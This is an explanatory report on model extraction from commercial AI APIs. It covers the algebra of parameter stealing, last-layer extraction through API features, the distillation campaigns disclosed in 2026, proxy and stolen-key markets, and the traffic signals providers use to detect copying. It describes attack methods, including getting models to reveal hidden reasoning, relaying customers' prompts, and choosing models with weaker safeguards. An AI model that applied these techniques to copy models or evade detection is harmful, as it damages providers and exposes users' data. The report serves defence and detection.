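# Detecting and responding to model extraction through API accounts and stolen keys

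## What is model extraction, and what do API keys have to do with it?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their strongest AI models on servers they control and sell access through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's program sends text to the model and receives an answer, and the customer pays by the amount of text. Model extraction means using those answers to copy the model, or some of what it can do, without access to its weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model). This takes a great many answers, and each request must include an API key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account to bill. Copying at scale therefore takes many accounts and keys, some of which are stolen.

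### One request, from key to bill

Suppose a small software company sells a tool that summarises contracts. Its server sends each contract to an OpenAI model, with the company's API key in a request header. OpenAI's *API Overview* describes the key as a "bearer" credential, which means that OpenAI serves anyone who presents it. OpenAI's servers use the key to find the organisation and project it belongs to, and count the usage against both. The organisation is the customer that gets billed. It can hold many keys and be divided into projects, which Anthropic calls workspaces. The model's answer comes back with a unique request ID and the customer's remaining allowance.

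An API key identifies an account, but not the person using it. Someone who copies a company's key from a leaked file gets the same service as the company's own server, and the company gets the bill. Other evidence, such as the network address of the request, may expose the thief.

Providers count text in tokens. OpenAI estimates that one token is about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, and it counts the hidden text that a reasoning model writes before its answer as output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model. At those prices, reading a 1,500-word contract (about 2,000 tokens) costs 1.6 cents, and writing a 750-word summary (about 1,000 tokens) costs 4 cents. The exchange (one request and its response) costs 5.6 cents in total, or 17.6 cents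 if the model first writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning. A million such exchanges without the reasoning would cost $56,000.

Usage limits also constrain extraction. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and on monthly spending. These apply to the whole organisation, so creating more keys doesn't raise them. Google likewise applies its limits per project, not per key. Anthropic's lowest standard tier caps spending at $500 a month, which buys about 8,900 of the contract summaries above. Buying a million in one month would take more than a hundred organisations on that tier, or one with enough history to reach the top standard tier, where the cap is $200,000. New organisations may start with even lower limits, which Anthropic says is partly to prevent fraud.

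Because each account's usage is limited, someone who wants millions of answers has to become a large customer or get around the limits. Copiers who can't or won't become large customers under their own names have to spread the work over many accounts or use the access of a customer whose limits are already high, for example with a stolen key.

### Copying a model, using it for free, stealing its weights

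Talk of "stolen AI" covers three harms that need different defences.

Model extraction copies a model's abilities through its answers, and the extractor may well pay for every token. RAND's *Model Extraction* describes it as systematically querying a model to train a clone, and rates the difficulty as low to moderate when there are no access controls or query limits.

In stolen-key abuse, which security companies also call LLMjacking or token jacking, the thief wants to use the model at someone else's expense and may not be trying to copy it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took a company's AI keys from its software vendors and used one of them for about three weeks to run the model in attacks on other organisations.

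In weight theft, an intruder or insider copies the model's parameters from the provider's machines and obtains an exact copy of the model. This does not involve the API, so monitoring customers' usage would not reveal it and revoking keys would not stop it. Protecting against it is a matter of data centre and staff security.

### Solving for the parameters, 2016 to 2024

Model extraction began with models far simpler than today's. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) studied cloud services, including Amazon's and Google's, that let customers train small predictive models and query them for a fee. Most of the services returned a precise probability with each predicted label. For some kinds of model, an attacker could use algebra to recover every parameter from these probabilities.

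The simplest case is logistic regression. The model takes *d* numbers as input, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant β, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β))

The attacker chose the inputs x and has read p off the API's response. Undoing the squeeze gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β

The left side is now a known number, and the right side is linear in d + 1 unknowns (the *d* weights and β). Each query gives one equation, so d + 1 queries give a system with exactly one solution, provided the query points don't all lie on one hyperplane (a straight line when there are two inputs).

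Three queries are enough to recover the parameters of a model with two inputs. Suppose the model returns 0.269 at (0, 0). The logarithm on the left is then −1, so β = −1. The point (1, 0) returns 0.731, which gives +1, so w₁ = 2. The point (0, 1) returns 0.119, which gives −2, so w₂ = −1. The attacker can now compute the model's output for any input without paying for another query. At (1, 1), for example, the output will be 0.5.

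Tramèr and colleagues tested this attack on logistic regressions they had trained themselves as stand-ins for a victim's. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. They estimated the cost on Google's platform at less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on *d*, so a model trained on an enormous data set costs no more to copy than one trained on a small data set. A small neural network with 2,225 unknowns was harder to copy, and took 11,125 queries to match more than 99.9% of the time. Returning only labels, without probabilities, raised the number of queries by up to a factor of 100 but did not stop the attack.

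This sort of algebra is hard to apply to large language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) give three reasons: the inputs are words, so an attacker can't change one slightly and observe how the output changes; the architecture contains parts that the known methods can't handle; and the models are orders of magnitude larger than any that researchers had extracted before. They recovered only the last layer.

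Just before a language model chooses its next token, it multiplies its hidden state, a list of *h* numbers, by a matrix W to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is large (about 100,000 tokens for GPT-4), and *h* is much smaller (a few thousand in the open models that the paper uses as examples). Every list of scores therefore lies in a space of only *h* dimensions. An attacker who collects more than *h* of these lists can find *h* by counting how many are independent, because the rest are combinations of those. A standard matrix decomposition then yields W, up to a change of coordinates. In a test on the open model Pythia-1.4B, the count levelled off at 2,048, which is the model's true *h*.

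Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the full score lists that OpenAI and Google withheld, using two API features: probabilities for the top few tokens, and a setting that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. For under $20, they extracted the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They estimated that doing the same for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000 in queries. Both companies then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. As of November 2024, published attacks had stolen only isolated components, such as the last layer and the decoding algorithm (the rule for choosing each next token), according to *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024).

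### Why distillation is the present concern

Carlini and colleagues distinguish between fidelity, where a copy behaves identically to the original on every input, and accuracy, where it does about as well on the tasks that matter to the copier. A company that wants a competitive coding assistant has little use for fidelity, and accuracy is much easier to achieve.

Model extraction works through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The copier gathers prompts in the areas of interest, sends them to the teacher, saves the answers, and trains the student to produce the same answer to the same prompt. Ordinary text answers are enough. In more elaborate versions, the copier asks the teacher to grade the student's work or tries to obtain the teacher's reasoning traces, the text it writes while working through a task. According to the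 *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, how much the student gains depends partly on how many outputs the copier can collect and how much computing power is available for training.

This leaves the provider in a worse position than in 2024, when OpenAI and Google could weaken the attack on the last layer by changing the features it relied on. Distillation relies on the model's replies, and although a provider can hide or summarise the reasoning trace, it can't withhold the replies without losing its customers.

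Distillation is often legitimate. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some models come with licences that let outsiders do the same. Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns that replicate a model's abilities without authorisation. A provider cannot determine scale, secrecy or permission from a single request. *DistillGuard* (2026), a study of defences, says that an API cannot distinguish a distillation query from a legitimate one.

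Providers object to model extraction for commercial and safety reasons. The Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic both argue that a student model picks up the teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible, since someone copying a model for its coding skill has no reason to collect its refusals. Both organizations also have a business interest in the conclusion.

### Routes to access

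A copier can open an account and break the terms of service, which commonly forbid training competing models on the outputs. This involves no stolen property, and the provider has a real customer's name to act against. Not every copier has this option. Anthropic does not sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

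Fraudulent accounts, opened with false identities, locations or payment details, evade both the regional bar and the spending caps. Running thousands of them is a specialized business, and many copiers leave it to a proxy service, a reseller that passes customers' requests to a model through accounts or keys it controls. In China people call such a business a transfer station. In *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), a station owner explained the illegal version to the magazine 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek). The operator registers or buys subscription accounts in bulk, pools them, places a relay server abroad, and sells the pooled access as if it were a standard API. Another owner estimated that 2,000 to 5,000 yuan was enough to start, since free software handles the forwarding and billing.

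Resellers charge very little. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes one package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, roughly $60. The second station owner's rule of thumb was that anything under a tenth of the official price probably depends on illicit supply, such as free trial credit obtained with stolen card details. Even at a tenth of the official price, the million exchanges in the calculation above would cost $5,600 instead of $56,000.

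Most people who buy from proxies want a model that is too expensive or that the provider doesn't sell where they live, and they aren't copying it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 such services, which it calls shadow APIs, through the code behind 187 academic papers. A shadow API hides its route to the model, which documented resellers disclose, and runs on the seller's own credentials. The operators of 15 of the 17 could not be identified.

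Stolen keys are the remaining route. A thief can use one directly or sell it on, and a proxy service is an obvious buyer.

### Where the two problems meet

Stolen API keys give proxy services access to models, and the proxies sell that access to people who use it for extraction. Anthropic says the labs it caught copying Claude generally used proxy services, which rely on false identities, stolen cards and stolen keys, often taken from legitimate companies. It had earlier found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with copying traffic mixed in with requests from unrelated customers. Proxies have little reason to turn copiers away. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy think tank IAPS, notes that proxies' revenue rises with volume, and copiers buy in volume.

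A copier can also get a model's outputs without sending it any requests, by buying them from a proxy. A proxy sits between users and the model and can save every exchange that passes through it. Anthropic reports that some proxies sell these transcripts to AI labs. Anthropic is an interested party, but China's Ministry of State Security, which has no evident reason to favour it, issued a similar warning in June 2026. According to 中国新闻周刊, the ministry said that some transfer stations intercept users' data and sell it to model makers for training.

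The size of the overlap between key theft and model extraction is much less certain than its existence. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the extraction used stolen keys rather than fraudulent accounts, and the Chinese station owners talk mostly about pooled subscriptions and free credit. Surely many stolen keys are never used to copy a model, and much of the copying can be done without them.

Who is harmed depends on how the copier gets access. When a copier pays through its own account, the provider is paid but loses some of its lead. Fraudulent accounts also leave the provider with unpaid usage, and if the card is stolen, the cardholder has to dispute the charges. A proxy's customers risk having their conversations sold, and they may not get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints at three services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Copiers who use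 a proxy may therefore be training on a cheaper model's answers.

A stolen key harms its owner most immediately, because the provider bills that company for the thief's usage. If the thief's usage reaches the monthly cap, Anthropic pauses the company's API access until the first of the next month unless the company obtains a higher limit, so the contract tool stops working for its paying users. If the thief used the key in a copying campaign, the provider's records link the copying to the victim's account.

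## What is known about real extraction campaigns?

Most of the public evidence about extraction campaigns comes from the US government and the targeted companies, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The companies can read and count the requests, which outsiders can't, but they also compete with the labs they accuse and have published totals and descriptions without the underlying logs.

### The disclosures of 2026

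In February 2026, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge but did not name any.

Later that month Anthropic accused the Chinese AI developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen models, ran by far the largest of these.

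The US government has also made accusations. In April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo blaming mostly China-based actors for extraction campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

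OpenAI published its own account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on September 30. It dates the earliest activity the company saw to the first week of July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports the company's figures. Low-level activity began on July 1 and grew until July 24 and 25, when OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the extraction pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

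| Accused operator | Period | Volume | Accounts and route | Main targets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None named | Up to February 2026 | Over 100,000 prompts | Not given | Gemini's reasoning | The Decoder |
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 exchanges | Coordinated accounts with shared payment methods | Reasoning, grading of answers | Anthropic, February |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Hundreds of fraudulent accounts of several types | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Anthropic, February |
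| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million exchanges | Fraudulent accounts and proxies | Agentic coding, tool use | Anthropic, February |
| Xiaomi | 20 days, March–April 2026 | Over 400,000 exchanges | Over 1,500 accounts via proxies | Coding sessions, grading of answers | Anthropic, September |
| Alibaba | May–July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges | Two pools of fraudulent accounts, nearly 5,000 in the first | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks | Anthropic, September |
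| Moonshot | May–July 2026 | Over 23 million exchanges | Proxy network, 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period | Reasoning traces | Anthropic, September |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days, June–July 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | 273 fraudulent accounts, used in rotation | Reasoning traces, data cleaning | Anthropic, September |
| DeepSeek | 14 days, July 2026 | Over 12.1 million exchanges | Proxy accounts, some shared with Alibaba | Reasoning traces | Anthropic, September |
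| Moonshot, for a "core cluster" only | July 1–28, 2026 | 16,000 matching prompts in the two peak days | 15,000 suspicious users by the end | Protected reasoning | Johnson |

Anthropic's September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Extraction may not have grown by that much, because the periods differ and Anthropic strengthened its detectors in between, so it may have caught more. Some exchanges also serve purposes other than copying answers. Zhipu sent over 3 million in ten days, and Anthropic says Zhipu used most of them to clean up outputs it had already collected.

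The load per account varied widely. February's total averaged about 670 exchanges per account. At Alibaba's peak, just over 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 each. Other accounts were no busier than an ordinary person's. Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests over 5,380 accounts in ten days, or five or six per account per day, and the prompts that OpenAI flagged at the July peak averaged four per user over two days.

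### What the copiers were after

The campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and agentic work, in which a model uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a long task. Anthropic considers these Claude's most distinctive abilities, and they are the ones a rival would have to spend the most to develop alone.

Some of the copying went beyond collecting answers to imitate. According to Anthropic's February disclosure, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Claude thus supplied the scores for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. DeepSeek also asked Claude for inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to steer away from censored subjects.

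MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An operator that can switch this fast presumably has an automated pipeline with a stock of prompts ready to send.

By the summer, several labs particularly wanted reasoning traces. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that some operators got models to restate reasoning the companies had meant to keep hidden.

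Zhipu also pursued cyber skills by having models solve hacking challenges that its researchers had built from public vulnerability data. It tried Anthropic's Fable model, gave up, and moved to an older Claude model and another US company's best model. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees switched because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. If so, Fable's safeguards diverted the campaign to other models.

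In some of the traffic, Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training infrastructure and research model architecture, much as a permitted customer might use it for engineering work. This isn't model extraction because it doesn't copy the model, but Anthropic objects to this use too, since it doesn't serve Chinese companies.

### How a proxy makes its money

A proxy service can sell two things: access to the model, and the conversations that pass through it.

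A network that sells access needs a steady supply of accounts because the provider keeps banning them. Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. After Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved to another. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that when accounts were banned before the February disclosure, replacements appeared within hours. The networks also spread their accounts across Anthropic's API and the cloud platforms that offer Claude, so losing one route doesn't shut them down.

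The NSA, CISA and FBI describe two further sources of model access: aggregators and premium subscriptions. Aggregators offer many companies' models through a single API and may strip out information about the customer. Chinese labs are said to buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. A subscription costs the same however much of its allowance is used, so keeping a shared account in constant use lowers the price of each answer.

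One network can serve very different buyers. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In a separate case, Anthropic found that an apparent single user was a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer was drafting a grant application for poxvirus research. The operators of a network of fake dating apps also reached Claude through Chinese proxies.

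A proxy that sells its users' conversations is paid twice for the same exchange, first by the user for the answer and later by a lab for a record of the question and answer. This could let the proxy sell access below its own cost, although no one has published financial records that show how often this happens. According to Anthropic, the Chinese AI company SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations. In such a case, the model provider sees only the traffic of the people who wrote the original prompts.

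MiniMax allegedly set up its own proxy through a shell company. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to harvest conversations, because the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not even MiniMax's own. The choice of models is weak evidence, because customers in China can get Chinese models directly, so any proxy there has reason to specialise in American ones. The hidden ownership is more suspicious, if Anthropic is right about it.

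### Users who didn't know they were talking to Claude

Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek also collected training data by passing their own customers' requests to Claude. When a customer sent a request to Kimi, Moonshot's model, Moonshot forwarded it to Claude through a proxy account, returned Claude's answer as if Kimi had written it, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in ten days, through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

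DeepSeek was more selective. It checked incoming requests for signs of a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and relayed some of those customers' requests to Claude. Such requests make good training material because programmers bring real problems and often work through them over many turns.

Xiaomi used its own MiMo models to answer customers, then saved the conversations and later ran them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model to collect these conversations, because most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending. Free trials are also a common way to promote new models, and the timing fits either motive.

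Relaying spares the lab from having to think up prompts, because its customers write them, and the prompts cover what customers want. It also makes the copying harder for the provider to see, because a real person wrote each request for an ordinary purpose. This makes the totals in the table harder to interpret, since an unknown part of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges came from people who only wanted an answer.

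These customers lost control of their data without knowing it. One person loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu into what they took to be Kimi and asked whether one individual was behaving abnormally. Anthropic thinks this user was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. An engineer building a system for a Chinese state-owned company exposed live passwords and internal code from several firms. DeepSeek relayed working credentials for a Russian government database. The conversations Xiaomi replayed were in at least a dozen languages and contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users. Many of these users had reached Xiaomi through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was sending their requests elsewhere.

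### How much of the attribution is public

In February Anthropic said it had attributed extraction campaigns to particular labs using IP addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure involved, and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same operators. It says it traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans.

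These are the right kinds of evidence, but Anthropic published only descriptions of them, so a reader can't look up the addresses or see which profile matched which account. The September report gives no more detail on this point, though it lists the web domains and a network address of the fake dating-app operation so that others can recognise it. The difference may be justified, because a lab that learned how Anthropic had identified it could avoid the same mistake next time. OpenAI told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

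OpenAI's accusation is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI blames individuals working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the July activity and says it is unclear whether the rest is related, so it would be wrong to attribute all 15,000 suspicious users to Moonshot. Johnson found no technical evidence in OpenAI's post for attributing even the core cluster.

The accusations are fairly credible because they overlap. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that Moonshot sought hidden reasoning in the summer of 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI also told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models and obtain their outputs. But the two companies share information about such attacks, so their accounts are not fully independent. They also have similar commercial interests, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

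A provider normally sees a copier's requests but not what the copier does with the answers, so claims that Claude's outputs went into a particular model are harder to support than claims about traffic. One exception is SenseTime, which, according to Anthropic, used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. That would have shown Anthropic the details. Anthropic also says that Alibaba's transcripts helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't publish its evidence.

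Shared proxies also make it easier to attribute requests to the wrong lab. If a network serves three labs, linking one of its accounts to Alibaba doesn't mean that every request on the network came from Alibaba. Linking an account to a lab's employee also doesn't always mean that the lab approved the work. That doubt is reasonable for small volumes, but hardly for a campaign that sent nearly 3 million requests in a day.

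### Testing the joint advisory

In the September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". By the end of September, Anthropic had accused all of these companies except StepFun. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic heavily championed the investigation, so the advisory probably rests in part on the same evidence as the companies' own disclosures.

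Some details in the agencies' account are wrong. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on January 20, 2025, before most of the listed models existed.

| When the American model came out | Models on the agencies' list |
|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024), and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini", if this means GPT-4o mini (July 2024) |
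| After R1, by the end of June 2025 | Claude 3.7 (February), Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Flash Preview (April), "GPT-4 Nano", presumably GPT-4.1 nano (April), Claude Sonnet 4 (May) |
| After June 2025 | Grok 4 (July), Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) |

At most three of the twelve models could have contributed to the original R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek kept releasing under the same names, including a new V3 in March 2025 and a new R1 in May. That would explain some of the other models on the list, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September and can't have been distilled by mid-2025.

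DeepSeek could still have used GPT-4 or GPT-4o for its original models and newer OpenAI models later. But whoever wrote the advisory evidently merged material from different periods without checking the dates, which is a reason to be careful with details in it that no other source confirms.

The lists for other companies have oddities too. Moonshot's includes gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI published that model's weights in 2025 under a licence that lets anyone download and build on them, so distilling it breaks no access restriction. The agencies also say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's September report says that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu. It says the vast majority of relayed requests in Moonshot's case went to Opus. The two accounts don't obviously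 match, though the agencies may know of something that Anthropic left out.

In the advisory, the agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is incomplete. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 presents it as the cost of the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. It was therefore wrong to treat $5.6 million as the whole cost of developing V3, whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything. To show that distillation accounts for much of the missing cost, the agencies would need to estimate how much data DeepSeek took and what it was worth, but they give no estimate.

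The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, not just a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is hard to interpret without a comparison. DeepSeek reports training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens of distilled text would be a tiny fraction of the total. However, it also reports using only about 800,000 examples in a major fine-tuning stage of R1, where a few hundred thousand good answers would matter a great deal. Distilled text could therefore be a small part of the data and still supply much of a model's skill at reasoning or coding. Finding out whether it does would require the companies' training records, or experiments that train the same model with and without the copied data.

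The advisory's attribution section repeats the claim about the Chinese government's awareness without giving evidence. The Ministry of State Security's June warning about transfer stations shows that at least one ministry knew about the resale of users' data, but not that it knew about or approved a particular lab's campaign. The NSA may well have secret intelligence on this, which outsiders can't assess.

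### The replies from China

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Its Ministry of Commerce said that U.S. threats of sanctions had no factual basis and applied double standards. It also said that Chinese models are very close to the leading American ones and already ahead in some abilities. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) dates the statement to July 27, eleven days after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

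Release dates are some evidence against copying. A lab needs access to a model, then time to collect its answers and train on them, so a lab that releases its own model at nearly the same time as a new American one is unlikely to have copied it. The lab could still have copied the previous American model. MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within a day also suggests that labs can start collecting answers almost immediately.

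The ministry replied to the September advisory in similar terms. According to the translation published by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, it called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter and said the United States was turning it into a political weapon. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry also accused Washington of seeking a monopoly on computing power. The foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, credited China's progress to self-reliance.

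In its introduction to a translation of the July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes a tension between the ministry's denial that Chinese companies distilled American models and its argument that distillation is widespread in both countries. The two positions are compatible, since a practice can be common without a particular company doing it. But the defence that everyone distils does not address the main complaint, which concerns false identities, stolen payment details and access that the provider had refused, none of which a company needs to distil its own model.

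The accused companies have said much less. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reported on September 10 that neither the foreign ministry nor, as far as was publicly known, the companies had rebutted the specific allegations. The companies' silence is not an admission, particularly since they are under threat of sanctions. But they could answer some of the allegations specifically. For example, Moonshot's server records would show whether it sent Kimi customers' requests to Claude.

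## Which signals in one account's traffic suggest extraction?

Anthropic says the copying campaigns it exposed in February differed from normal use in the volume, structure and focus of their prompts. Each of these differences also appears in some honest customers' traffic, so a single signal can justify a closer look at an account but rarely proves extraction.

### What the provider has to record

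To measure these signals, a provider needs an entry in its logs for every request, with at least the following fields.

| Field | What the provider can work out from it |
|---|---|
| API key and account | How much each customer uses, and through which key |
| Time | Daily rhythm, and how soon after sign-up heavy use began |
| Model | How quickly the customer moves to a new release |
| Tokens in and out | Cost of the usage, and the length of prompts and answers |
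| Network origin | Country, type of connection, number of places using one account |
| Client software | Which program claims to have sent the request |
| Prompt features | Shared templates, subject matter, type of task |

The account's own file adds the sign-up date, the plan and the customer's stated business.

A copier can falsify some of these fields. The client software field holds whatever name the sending program supplies, so a script can pass for an ordinary coding tool. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the government's September advisory describes systems that automatically strip identifying metadata from requests. The time, model and token counts are more reliable because the provider records them itself.

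Storing every prompt would give investigators the most evidence, but customers send confidential material, and some have contracts that forbid the provider to keep it. A provider can instead compute features when the request arrives and discard the text. It might keep a fingerprint of the prompt's fixed opening, a topic label and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. But once the text is gone, investigators can't compute new features for old traffic. If they learn in September that a copier favoured a particular phrase, they can't search June's prompts to find out which accounts were sending it then.

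### How much, how fast and on what plan

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to monitor enterprise-scale throughput, new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, and how a customer's usage compares with its subscription. According to the security news site CyberInsider, their advisory also lists round-the-clock automated activity and accounts shared across several IP addresses.

Copiers send a lot of requests because a student model needs a lot of examples. According to SecureWorld, the agencies describe query volumes of thousands to millions on a single topic, "far exceeding legitimate use". The upper end of that range is certainly unusual, but a company that summarises contracts routinely sends thousands of queries on one topic. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) makes the same objection and concludes that volume alone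 can't establish malicious activity. Even at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, its accounts averaged about 850 exchanges a day each, or one every 100 seconds. One programmer's coding agent can match that, since it sends a new request after each file it reads or test it runs.

Round-the-clock use is a slightly better sign of automation. A simple measure is the number of requests in the quietest hour of the day divided by the number in the busiest. A tool for office workers might get 20 requests at four in the morning and 1,000 at eleven, a ratio of 0.02. For a script working through a list of prompts, the ratio stays close to 1. But it also stays close to 1 for a business that has customers in every time zone, or one that feeds documents to the model from a queue that never empties.

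Some extraction traffic also follows people's daily schedules. The Kimi requests that Moonshot relayed to Claude presumably rose and fell over its customers' day. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore, which keeps the same time as Beijing, or in Japan, which is an hour ahead, so the timing of the requests would have fit the accounts' false locations.

A new account that reaches its limits within hours suggests that the operator prepared in advance. Copiers also have a reason to hurry, because the provider may ban the account within days and they would then lose any unused allowance. But a company moving a finished product from a rival provider also starts at full load, as does a developer who signs up because of a deadline. Copiers can avoid this signal by starting slowly, but they then get less use out of each account before it is banned.

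The ratio of usage to subscription fee matters only for flat-rate plans, because API customers pay for each token. The provider can price the subscriber's tokens at API rates and divide by the fee. Someone who pays $20 a month and uses tokens that would cost $600 through the API has a ratio of 30. Copiers and resellers push this ratio as high as the plan allows. But flat-rate plans also attract legitimate heavy users, such as programmers who leave agents running overnight, whose ratios may be just as high.

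Sharing is harder to explain innocently. If one personal subscription is active in four cities within an hour, several people are probably using it. Even so, a traveller with a phone, a laptop and a virtual private network can appear in three places at once. A shared account may also just belong to a few friends saving money, who have no interest in training a model. (An API key that suddenly appears in a new country may have been stolen, which calls for a different response.)

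### What the prompts have in common

Anthropic's February report includes an approximate version of a prompt that copiers used to make Claude act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. A single request like this could come from anyone, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. If they were spread evenly, each account sent only on the order of a hundred, so an analyst who examined one account would have had much less evidence.

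A common way to find near-duplicates is to break each prompt into overlapping runs of, say, five words and compare the sets:

J(A, B) = (runs that appear in both prompts) / (runs that appear in either prompt)

Identical prompts have a J of 1, and unrelated prompts have a J close to 0. Extraction produces high scores because a program writes the prompts by inserting new material into a template, but nearly every legitimate product built on an API does the same. The contract tool, for example, sends the same instructions with every contract, so its prompts would have a high J when the contracts are short. Removing the shared text and examining what remains is therefore more useful.

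Extraction prompts often cover a subject systematically. A copier pays for every answer and learns little from asking the same thing twice, so it has reason to work through a field with few repeats and few gaps. Ordinary use is less even. A medical chatbot, for example, gets many questions about colds and very few about rare enzyme disorders. The provider can sort prompts into topics, count how many an account has touched, and measure how evenly its requests are spread across them. However, textbook publishers, companies building a help centre and researchers testing a model on a standard set of questions also produce even coverage.

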